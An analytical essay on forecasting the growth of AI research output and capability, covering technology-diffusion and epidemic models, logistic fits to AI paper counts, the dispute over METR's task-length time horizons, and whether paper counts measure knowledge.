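Vehicle registrations in the United States grew by more than 30% in every year from 1901 to 1917, and by more than 10% in every year until 1926. Electricity use grew more slowly but for much longer, averaging about 7% a year from 1920 to 1970. Generation then grew by 4.1% a year in the 1970s and 0.8% a year in the 2000s. Open Data Pages dates the sharp rise in AI papers on arXiv to 2012, so by 2025 it had lasted about 14 years, compared with 17 years for the fastest growth in vehicle registrations.

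The number of vehicles in the United States last grew by more than 30% in 1917, but the country had 48 times as many vehicles in 2006 as it did that year. Similarly, even if the percentage growth of AI papers slows, most of the AI papers that will ever exist may still be unwritten.

The next table uses the historical records to project the number of AI papers, instead of assuming that the current growth rate will continue. It starts from the 258,000 papers that Stanford HAI counted for 2024 and applies the growth that followed the two closest matches, electricity in 1949–1960 and vehicles in 1920–1931.

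| Path after 2024 | AI papers in 2034 | AI papers in 2044 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at 8.8% a year | 600,000 | 1.4 million |
| Same growth as US electricity after 1960 | 522,000 | 778,000 |
| Same growth as US vehicles after 1931 | 345,000 | 513,000 |

Both historical paths fall well below the constant-rate path by 2044 because growth slowed in both records. They differ by about half, even though they follow periods with similar growth rates. The vehicle path includes the Depression and the Second World War, whose effects on car ownership have no obvious counterpart in academic publishing.

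Two technologies are too few to give a reliable base rate, and cars and electricity are not a random sample. People compare AI with them because nearly everyone in rich countries ended up using both, and rarely think of technologies that grew quickly for a few years and then disappeared. Comin and Hobijn's dataset of 104 technologies would be a better sample, although it also favours technologies that spread widely enough for governments to keep records of them.

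## Growth models and the record of their forecasts

Projections of AI papers to 2044 ranged from 513,000 to 1.4 million a year, depending on which past growth path they followed. Growth models are meant to narrow this range by building on an explanation of why growth speeds up and later slows. Several quite different explanations lead to the same S-shaped curve, and not all of them apply to papers.

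### Imitation among users

In *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how 12 innovations, including the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine, spread among large firms in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. He assumed that a firm becomes more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors do, because their experience makes the investment look less risky. Adoption then follows a logistic curve. It is slow at first because there are few firms to copy, speeds up as more firms adopt, and slows again when few are left to do so.

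Mansfield then found that the growth rate r was higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that needed a larger investment. Innovations took an average of 7.8 years to reach half the firms, but individual times ranged from 0.9 to 15 years.

Pure imitation can't explain the first user, who has nobody to imitate. Frank Bass dealt with this in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which he tested on the sales of 11 household goods. If F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which new buyers appear, the Bass model is

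f(t)/(1 − F(t)) = p + q·F(t)

The left side of the equation is the rate at which people who have not yet bought do so. The parameter p is the rate at which they buy without influence from earlier buyers, for example after seeing an advertisement, and q measures how much the total rate rises as ownership grows. With p = 0 and a few existing owners, the equation gives a logistic curve with r = q.

Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) averaged 213 applications of such models and found p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. At these values, non-owners buy at a rate of 3% a year at the start and 22% once half the market owns the product. Ownership reaches 33% of the market after five years and 81% after ten. New purchases peak after 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual buyers have the product.

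The Bass model also needs a third number, the size of the market, to turn shares into sales. This is the hardest of the three to estimate early on, for the same reason that the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate.

### Differences in profitability

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Zvi Griliches explained the S-shaped spread of hybrid seed mainly by what farmers stood to gain from it. He fitted logistic curves to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed in each American state, and compared the curves' starting dates, growth rates and ceilings.

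The starting date depended mostly on the seed companies, which had to breed separate hybrids for each region and began with the most promising markets. The growth rate, r, and the ceiling depended on farmers' profits. Hybrid seed raised yields by a roughly similar percentage everywhere, so it was worth more per acre where yields were already high. In Iowa r was about 1.0, and farmers went from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in a little over four years. In Alabama r was about half as large, the change took twice as long, and the ceiling was about 80% of corn land, compared with nearly all of it in Iowa.

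Differences between users can produce an S-shaped curve even if nobody imitates anyone. Suppose the price of a machine falls steadily and each farm buys one when the price drops below what the machine is worth to that farm. If a few farms gain a lot, most gain a moderate amount and a few gain little, then sales start slowly, speed up and slow down again. This explanation fits the spread of electricity to farms better than Mansfield's account of imitation, since farmers who could see their neighbours' electric lights still had to wait until a line was affordable.

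A good logistic fit therefore doesn't show why a technology is spreading, and forecasts of its ceiling depend on the reason. If the technology spreads by imitation, the ceiling is the number of people who could ever copy it, but if it spreads because of differences in profitability, the ceiling is the number for whom it is profitable, which rises whenever the technology gets cheaper or better.

### Ideas that spread by contact

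William Goffman and Vaun Newill (1964) applied the mathematics of epidemics to research in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*. In their analogy, an idea is the infectious material and a researcher can catch it by reading a paper or talking to a colleague. The simplest version divides N researchers into S who could still take up the idea, I who are working on it, and a remainder who have moved on. The number at work on the idea changes at the rate

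dI/dt = β·S·I/N − γ·I

Here β is the rate at which an active researcher passes the idea to others when nearly everyone is still susceptible, and γ is the rate at which active researchers drop it. At the start S is close to N, so I grows exponentially at the rate β − γ. Growth slows as fewer susceptible researchers remain. If nobody drops the idea, γ is zero and the curve is logistic.

The ratio β/γ is the average number of people to whom one early researcher passes the idea, and the idea spreads only if this ratio exceeds 1. For example, if each researcher passes the idea on once every two years and works on it for 20 years, then β is 0.5, γ is 0.05 and the ratio is 10, even though each researcher passes the idea on infrequently.

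In *The Power of a Good Idea* (2006), Luís Bettencourt and colleagues fitted several epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of calculation in particle physics, through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union after the Second World War. The fits gave the idea a long lifetime, unlike most infections, and reflected deliberate efforts to spread it, such as training young physicists. In *Population Modeling of the Emergence and Development of Scientific Fields* (2008), Bettencourt and a different group of colleagues fitted similar models to the number of authors in six fields, including carbon nanotubes and quantum computing. They also found that the number of new papers grew faster than the number of new authors in some fields and more slowly in others.

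Price argued more simply that the literature would level off because research needs people and money. He calculated in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that another hundredfold increase would leave two scientists for every man, woman and child. A hundredfold increase takes 100 years at a doubling time of 15 years, so such growth must end within about a century, but his argument can't be used to predict when it will slow down or at what level it will stop.

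### Papers are produced, not adopted

All the adoption models count users, who can each adopt a technology only once, whereas a researcher can write papers for decades. The epidemic models can explain why the number of people working on an idea levels off, but the number of papers also depends on how many each person publishes. AI itself can change that rate, as the surge in arXiv submissions in 2026 suggests.

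A ceiling also means something different for a running total of papers than for car ownership. Households keep driving and replacing their cars after ownership reaches its ceiling, but a running total of papers can level off only if research stops, because every new paper raises it. If annual output levelled off at 300,000 papers, the total would keep rising by 300,000 a year. A logistic curve is therefore plausible for the number of active researchers, and perhaps for annual output, but using one for all the papers ever written would imply that the field dies out.

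Fields sometimes die out, and papers on one method, such as expert systems, may follow the epidemic pattern of growth and decline. But people apply the label "artificial intelligence" to new methods as old ones fade, so the AI literature can keep growing even as the literature on each method comes to an end.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Even when a logistic curve is the right model, its ceiling is hard to estimate early on, and the range of possible ceilings is far wider for papers than for household ownership. For example, a field might start at 10,000 papers a year, with a continuous growth rate of 0.3 and a ceiling of either 1 million or 10 million papers a year.

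| Year | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10 million | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 43,300 | 44,700 | 44,800 |
| 10 | 169,000 | 197,000 | 201,000 |
| 15 | 476,000 | 827,000 | 900,000 |
| 20 | 803,000 | 2.9 million | 4.0 million |

A tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the count by 3% in year 5, which is no more than a catalogue might gain from late additions, and by 74% in year 15. In year 5, when the forecast is most useful, forecasters cannot tell from the data which ceiling is right. They can in year 20, but the forecast is least useful by then.

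In practice the growth rate, r, is also unknown, which makes the problem worse. Raising r from 0.300 to 0.306 would give the curve with the lower ceiling the same value in year 5 as the curve with the higher one. When someone estimates r and the ceiling together, a small change in r can offset a very large change in the ceiling.

### Price's forecast and the electricity planners

The number of papers published worldwide still grows by about 5% a year, contrary to Price's expectation that science would level off.

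Price was closer to being right about individual countries. American output barely grew between 2014 and 2024, and most of the worldwide increase came from China and India. The limits on people and money that he described seem to have been real, but more countries developed large research systems, which raised the limit on world output.

American electricity planners overestimated growth in demand. Demand had doubled about every ten years since 1920, and the Federal Power Commission's *1970 National Power Survey* projected that this would continue almost unchanged. Its forecast for 1990 was nearly 6 trillion kWh, close to four times the 1970 level. Actual generation in 1990 was about 3 trillion kWh, or twice the 1970 level.

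Forecasters were slow to adjust when growth in electricity demand slowed. In *The NERC Fan* (1985), Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck examined the ten-year forecasts that NERC, the utilities' reliability council, published each year. From 1974, each forecast was lower than the one before, so the lines form a fan when plotted together. Demand had grown steadily for fifty years, long enough for the trend to seem permanent, but that growth ended when electricity stopped getting cheaper.

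### A test on 53 technologies

Two famous failures are too few to show how often forecasts succeed. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested trend forecasts systematically, using the costs of 53 technologies that ranged from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. For each past year, Farmer and Lafond extended the trend from the previous five years of cost changes, without using later data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

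They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of cost, then

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

where μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In an ordinary regression line, a bad year has no lasting effect, because costs return to the line. In a random walk, every shock permanently moves the starting point for later years. A forecast τ years ahead, based on the last m yearly changes, then has an expected squared error, measured in units of K², of

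Ξ(τ) = ((m − 1)/(m − 3))·(τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The term τ²/m comes from the error in estimating the trend, which matters more for longer forecasts. The fraction in front accounts for estimating K from the same few years.

The table shows what this means for a technology with K = 0.1, whose costs typically deviate from their trend by about 10% in a year. A factor of 2 means a typical forecast is twice or half the true value.

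| Years ahead | Typical error, 5 yearly changes | Typical error, 20 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.17 | Factor of 1.11 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.56 | Factor of 1.30 |
| 10 | Factor of 2.17 | Factor of 1.51 |
| 20 | Factor of 4.11 | Factor of 1.95 |

The simple formula did surprisingly well. However, Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years tended to come in runs, which makes errors larger, so they adjusted the formula for this. They conclude that trends sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting is useless.

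Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. Across the 53 technologies, K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling at a continuous rate of 0.84 a year, and its K was 0.83. Rapid growth in a measure of AI is therefore a reason to give forecasts of it wider margins of error.

The test made trends look somewhat more reliable than they would be in real forecasting. The original collection had 66 technologies, and Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen reliably over the whole record, including nuclear power and crude oil. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond also mention that expert forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

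*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares these time trends with Wright's law, which links costs to the total amount produced. Wright's law gave only slightly smaller errors, and in the vast majority of cases the two methods missed in the same direction by a similar amount.

Costs have no obvious equivalent of everyone owning a car, so this record doesn't show how well people forecast saturation. But the error formula can roughly estimate the uncertainty in a forecast of paper counts. If we assume that annual growth in AI papers varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.06, then with the 11 yearly changes since 2013, the typical error ten years ahead is a factor of 1.34. The constant-growth projection of 600,000 papers in 2034 then becomes a range of about 450,000 to 800,000. The projection that follows the path of American electricity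 after 1960 (522,000) is inside this range, while the one that follows vehicles after 1931 (345,000) is well below it.

### Logistic curves fitted to AI papers and systems

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* models AI as a series of waves, each with its own logistic curve:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave i, aᵢ is the ceiling, wᵢ is the inverse of the growth rate r, and mᵢ is the midpoint, when growth in absolute numbers is fastest. The paper fits three waves to the running total of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, with midpoints in 1957, 1993 and 2024. It fits a single wave to arXiv's AI papers from 2008 to 2023, with a midpoint in late 2024. It concludes that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the current wave will fade around 2035–2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a new one.

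The paper defines the last stage of a wave as ending 3.63·w after the midpoint, when the curve has reached 97% of its ceiling, so the end date follows almost directly from the fit. If the early data give a poor estimate of the ceiling, they also give poor estimates of the midpoint and the end date.

For arXiv, the fitted ceiling a is about 389,000 papers in total and w is 3.09 years. Annual output on such a curve peaks at a/(4w), or about 31,500 papers, and then falls. Tang and colleagues counted more AI preprints than that in 2019, and MoClaw counted 114,888 in 2025. Those counts cover different sets of categories, so the levels aren't strictly comparable. The direction of change is a fairer test of the forecast, which has annual output starting to decline in 2026. But the number of papers listed in arXiv's AI category rose by about 40% in 2025 and by a similar percentage in the first nine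 months of 2026.

The forecasts for individual subjects look no better. The curve for computational linguistics, which includes language models, has its midpoint in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release.

The fits are also inconsistent. For the latest wave of AI systems, the ceiling for all systems is 1,665, but the ceilings for academia, industry and collaborations between them add up to only 1,192. The midpoint for all systems is 2024, later than the midpoints for academia (2017), industry (2022) and collaborations (2021). Growth in a total cannot peak after growth in all its parts has peaked, so either a large group of unclassified systems explains the difference or the ceilings are unreliable.

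The three-wave model fits the history of AI systems far better than a single exponential curve. Its ten adjustable numbers for all systems should give it a closer fit, but the paper compares the models using the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, and the three-wave model scores 168.55 against 443.68 for the exponential. The log-periodic power law, which comes from the study of financial bubbles and describes growth that speeds up towards a critical date, scores 168.88. This is practically a tie with the three-wave model, although the two predict very different futures.

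### The dispute over METR's task lengths

The best-known exponential trend in AI is in the difficulty of tasks that models can complete, not the number of papers. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon does not mean the model works for two hours, since AI agents usually finish much faster than people.

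The original result was that horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the data support a slowdown equally well. They fitted a logistic (sigmoid) curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper, at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

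They also propose a reason why overall progress looks exponential for a while. In their second model, an AI model's horizon depends on the product of its basic ability and its ability to reason step by step, each of which follows its own sigmoid. The inflection point is November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning, so reasoning takes off as basic ability slows.

They prove a general version of this for k technologies that mature one after another at equal intervals. Before the first matures, the product grows at a continuous rate of k. As each technology levels off, the rate falls, and it reaches zero after the last one. In this model, exponential growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving.

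The paper's comparison of fits is weaker evidence for the sigmoid than it looks. The sigmoid has an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise exactly this error, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm. Squared errors in minutes also give most of the weight to the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes, counts ten times as much as a twofold miss on GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, and say they want to offer a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast.

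METR responds on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that a logistic curve is a poor fit because growth in the horizon shows no sign of slowing. It adds that when such a curve is fitted only to its left side, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, as in the ceiling example above. This objection applies equally to the logistic fit in METR's original paper. According to Ge and colleagues, that fit put the inflection far in the future, but because such fits are unstable, it is not evidence for a distant ceiling either.

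### What later AI models showed

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimated 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. Estimates like these put the curve at roughly 110 minutes in June 2025, so an inflection point on that date would imply a ceiling of about 220 minutes, or less than four hours.

The next estimates were above it. METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the old and new estimates for several models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the one for GPT-6 Astra from METR's November update. A work week here means 40 hours.

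| AI model | Time horizon | Multiple of the sigmoid's ceiling | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 hours | 0.8 | METR, old tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 1.3 | METR, old tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 3.3 | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a work week | 11 | Faisal |

METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper by Ge and colleagues appeared, but the paper's data end with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That estimate alone could not have settled the matter, because its margin of error ran from under two hours to 21 hours. The later models leave little doubt, since the ceiling would be under six hours even if the new tasks raised every horizon by 55%, as they did for GPT-5.

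The two-part model is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max until then, it would have reached about 6.4 hours. Both abilities would have passed their inflection points by that date, so each could at most double again, and the horizon could at most quadruple, to about 26 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week exceeds that limit. This test is less strict than the first because the tasks have changed. Progress could also still depend on a succession of new techniques, if further ones arrived in time.

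METR was right that growth had not slowed, but its original trend was also too slow. Doubling every seven months from the newer estimate of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5 gives about 19 hours a year later, half the observed figure. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative. A 40-hour horizon by November is at the upper end of her range, with more than a month left in the year.

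### Whether the trend is speeding up

METR's average doubling time is 196 days when measured since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These averages come from the same record and suggest growth faster than exponential. In the model of Ge and colleagues, by contrast, growth should have slowed as basic ability matured.

The doubling time since 2024 depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. It was 109 days with METR's old task set and 89 days with the new one, about a fifth shorter. According to Faisal, the November update gives about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is slower growth than the 89-day figure, but the update used longer and more open-ended tasks, so the comparison shows neither a slowdown nor a further acceleration.

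The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number leaves the growth rate unchanged, just as a count that misses the same share of papers every year does. The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had. Even divided by 2.3, GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a work week would be about 17 hours, far above the sigmoid's ceiling.

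The measurement is weakest for long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the set of 228 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. METR warns on its results page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

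Equal multiples of an AI time horizon may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, and compares this with the time humans take to do it. Difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. However, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in early 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour two years later, so some of the rapid growth between them may have come from the range where difficulty hardly rises.

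Their result also shows how much the description depends on the unit. Outside that stretch, a horizon that doubles at a constant rate corresponds to a linear rise in the difficulty of the tasks AI can do, so the same data can be described as exponential growth in task length or as constant progress in difficulty.

Progress on tasks that a computer cannot check is less clear. In the November update, AI models designed new tests of AI, but METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, the same article reports that METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. AI models have improved at these tasks too, but nobody has a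 doubling time for that improvement.

A different measure gives some evidence of acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

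A lengthening doubling time would be an earlier and more reliable sign of a ceiling than any fitted curve. On a logistic curve, the doubling time has risen by a third when the horizon reaches a quarter of the ceiling, and has doubled when it reaches half. Starting from 3.6 months, it would rise to 4.8 and then 7.2 months. This check doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling, K, but METR would have to keep the same tasks long enough to compare one year with the next.

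## Paper counts compared with measures of knowledge and AI capability

METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, while the number of AI papers takes 8.2 years to double in Stanford HAI's count. Treating the growth in papers as a sign of progress assumes that a given increase in papers brings a fairly predictable increase in knowledge or capability. Several studies can be used to check this assumption, although they measure progress in very different ways.

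### Computing power, researchers and output

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) compared several measures of AI output with the computing power and labour used to produce it in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*. Some of their records go back about five decades.

| Measure | Doubling time | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers | About 10 years | 7% |
| AI patents | About 10 years | 7% |
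| Index of benchmark results | 2.5–3 years | 26–32% |
| Computing resources | About 2 years | 41% |

To explain why papers grow so much more slowly than computing power, they use a production function, a formula from economics that links output to the resources used:

Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8

Y is output, such as papers per year. K is the stock of computing power, estimated from American investment in computers, the falling price of computing and how fast old machines wear out. L is the number of Americans working as computer scientists or systems analysts, and A is productivity and everything else that affects output. Doubling K alone raises output by 15%, while doubling L alone raises it by 74%.

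Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum of growth rates:

r(Y) = r(A) + 0.2·r(K) + 0.8·r(L)

If computing power doubles every two years, its continuous growth rate is 0.347 per year. A fifth of that is 0.069, which gives a doubling time of ten years, the same as the observed doubling time for papers. But this explanation fits only if the number of computer scientists stays constant. If that number also grew by 3% a year, the predicted doubling time would fall to 7.4 years.

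Douglas and Verstyuk based the exponents on the share of income that goes to employees, rather than choosing them to fit the data. In a competitive market, employers hire until one more worker adds only as much output as the worker costs. In this formula, an additional worker adds 0.8·Y/L, so paying all L workers that amount takes 80% of output. The employees' share of income therefore equals the exponent on labor. In American research and development services in 2017, employees received about 80% of the value the industry added, compared with about 55% in the whole economy.

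That industry covers far more than AI, and the share for computing is probably much higher at companies that train large models. But the 20% that doesn't go to employees also includes spending on things other than computers, such as energy, so Douglas and Verstyuk think 0.2 could be an upper bound.

With the exponents fixed, the only quantity left to estimate was the average level of A, which moves each predicted curve up or down without changing its slope. The table shows how well the curves fit, where 1 is a perfect score.

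| Output measure | Observations | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Ratings of chess programs | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of benchmark results | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification benchmark | 12 | 0.66 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model can get a high R² on a rising series even when its growth rate is far off. If the logarithm of a series follows a straight line with slope b, and the model predicts a line with slope c through the same average, then R² is 1 − (1 − c/b)². A model that predicts only half the true growth rate therefore still scores 0.75, so a score of 0.73 for the benchmark index doesn't show that the model gets the index's growth rate right.

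In the last decade of the data, the model also usually overestimated paper counts and tended to underestimate benchmark results. Since 2012, patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark index, while papers have grown more slowly than both.

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, although their model holds it constant. As a rough indicator, they compare the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with American investment in computer equipment. The ratio rose from 3% in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Adding that growth to K shortens the predicted doubling time only from ten years to seven. They also cite research that found the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months over the same period. If K had grown that fast, the model would predict that output doubled every two and a half years, which matches the benchmark index but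 makes the prediction for papers much worse.

More research activity can raise the benchmark index faster even when the improvements are no larger, so the index isn't a pure measure of capability either. It draws on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, and its growth depends on the average size of improvements and on their number relative to the number of combinations added in the past year. In a simplified version without weights, suppose researchers added 100 combinations in the past year. Improving the record on ten combinations by an average of 5% would raise the index by 0.5%, while improving it on 20 by the same average would raise it by 1%.

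Douglas and Verstyuk acknowledge other weaknesses. Their sample is small, with only a few decades of annual figures, each closely related to the one before. They apply the 2017 pay share to the whole period, and some benchmarks have a maximum score. They also note that A could be growing exponentially, perhaps because AI makes AI research more productive. In that case, neither computing power nor the number of researchers would fully explain the growth in output.

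### Knowledge measured from citations

Benchmarks cover only what AI systems can do. For knowledge in general, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the literature grew exponentially while knowledge rose by about the same amount each year.

They measure knowledge from citations, treating each paper as a belief and each citation as a sign that one belief builds on another. Their index is the difference between two kinds of entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

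knowledge index = Shannon entropy − structural entropy

Shannon entropy is the uncertainty in the network ignoring how papers build on each other, and structural entropy is the uncertainty that remains after accounting for that structure. The more the structure reduces uncertainty, the more knowledge the network contains by this definition.

The data include 213 million publications with 1.76 billion citations, and 7.6 million American patents. The index starts in 1920 for publications and 1990 for patents because citations were too sparse before then. Kang and colleagues fitted linear and exponential curves to the first 70% of each series and tested the forecasts on the rest. The linear curve described the index better for both publications and patents. The index was also linear within individual disciplines, but the slope sometimes changed, more often when a field had produced a highly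 disruptive paper.

The result depends heavily on the unit, because entropy is logarithmic. If citations are spread evenly over N papers, the Shannon entropy is log₂(N).

| Papers | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 19.9 bits |
| 2 million | 20.9 bits |
| 4 million | 21.9 bits |
| 8 million | 22.9 bits |

Each doubling of the literature adds one bit of entropy, so exponential growth in papers produces linear growth in entropy. The knowledge index subtracts one entropy from another and may not follow this pattern exactly, but a straight line is unsurprising for a logarithmic measure of an exponentially growing network. Raising 2 to the power of the index would turn the line into an exponential curve. The straight line therefore can't show that knowledge is falling behind the literature.

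To find support that doesn't depend on their index, Kang and colleagues collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time from conjecture to proof. The art gallery problem took two years, while the Kepler conjecture took 387. But a constant time to proof doesn't imply linear growth. If mathematicians posed twice as many conjectures every decade and each took 40 years to prove, the number of proofs would also double every decade. The sample also leaves out conjectures that were still open or had been disproved.

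Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their index is new and not yet widely accepted, and that it does not take the papers' content into account. About 9% of papers account for 91% of the index. Despite this inequality, a count of papers can still track activity if the mix of important and minor papers stays the same, as Price argued.

Measures that don't use a logarithm give better evidence that knowledge grows more slowly than the literature. Zhang found that the number of articles in the English Wikipedia has grown slightly more slowly than linearly since 2006. The fitted formula predicts about 250,000 new articles a year between 2023 and 2026, which would lower annual growth from 3.7% to 3.4%. The number of academic papers that Wikipedia cites has also grown almost linearly. However, volunteers' time limits both numbers, and a new result often belongs in an existing article rather than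 a new one.

Another approach is to count distinct phrases in the titles of papers. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, describes work by Staša Milojević that takes the same number of phrases from each year's titles, so that years with more papers do not automatically score higher. The variety of phrases rose from 1900 to 2005 and then declined until 2020. The decline means either that researchers were concentrating on fewer ideas or that they had started to use more standard terms.

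### More research for the same rate of progress

More papers can also be a sign that progress is getting harder. In a working paper with almost the same title as Clancy's review, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

research productivity = growth rate / effective number of researchers

The growth rate can be for crop yields, chip density or the productivity of the whole economy. The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the pay of highly skilled workers, so it also reflects money spent on equipment.

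The best-known example in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* is Moore's law. Chip density kept doubling at the same pace, but each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this field fell by 6.8% a year. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The journal version, quoted in *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), concludes that research effort must double every 13 years to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

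If the same were true of AI, the growth in papers would greatly overstate any acceleration in progress. Suppose research effort grows at a continuous rate of 0.084 a year, as Stanford HAI's paper count did, and research productivity falls at 0.068 a year, as it did for chips. The rate of progress then grows at only 0.016 a year and takes 43 years to double, while the number of papers doubles in eight.

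The main objection is that Bloom and colleagues test for constant percentage gains, when constant absolute gains might be a fairer test. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. As yields grew from 100 to 150 bushels per acre, that annual gain shrank from 1.5% of the yield to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third in percentage terms but didn't change in bushels.

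Bloom and colleagues chose percentages as their unit to test the assumption, standard in models of economic growth, that a constant research effort can sustain constant percentage growth. They call the unit "just a convenient definition" and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Another objection is that progress comes from new technologies as well as improvements to old ones. Clancy cites Guzey and Rischel for this argument and illustrates it with the car, which replaced the horse without anyone breeding faster horses. Broad measures such as lives saved and firms' sales should capture such changes, because a new medicine or product can raise them whatever technology it uses. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by these measures too, including at more than 85% of the firms they studied.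 But a firm's sales depend on much besides research.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the production of ideas from their economic effects. It finds that American firms get more patents from each unit of research than they used to, but that firms' average growth has declined after accounting for growth in patents. The paper treats a patent as an idea, which has the same problem as treating a paper as a unit of knowledge. If firms now file patents for smaller inventions, patents per unit of research will rise even if ideas are no easier to find.

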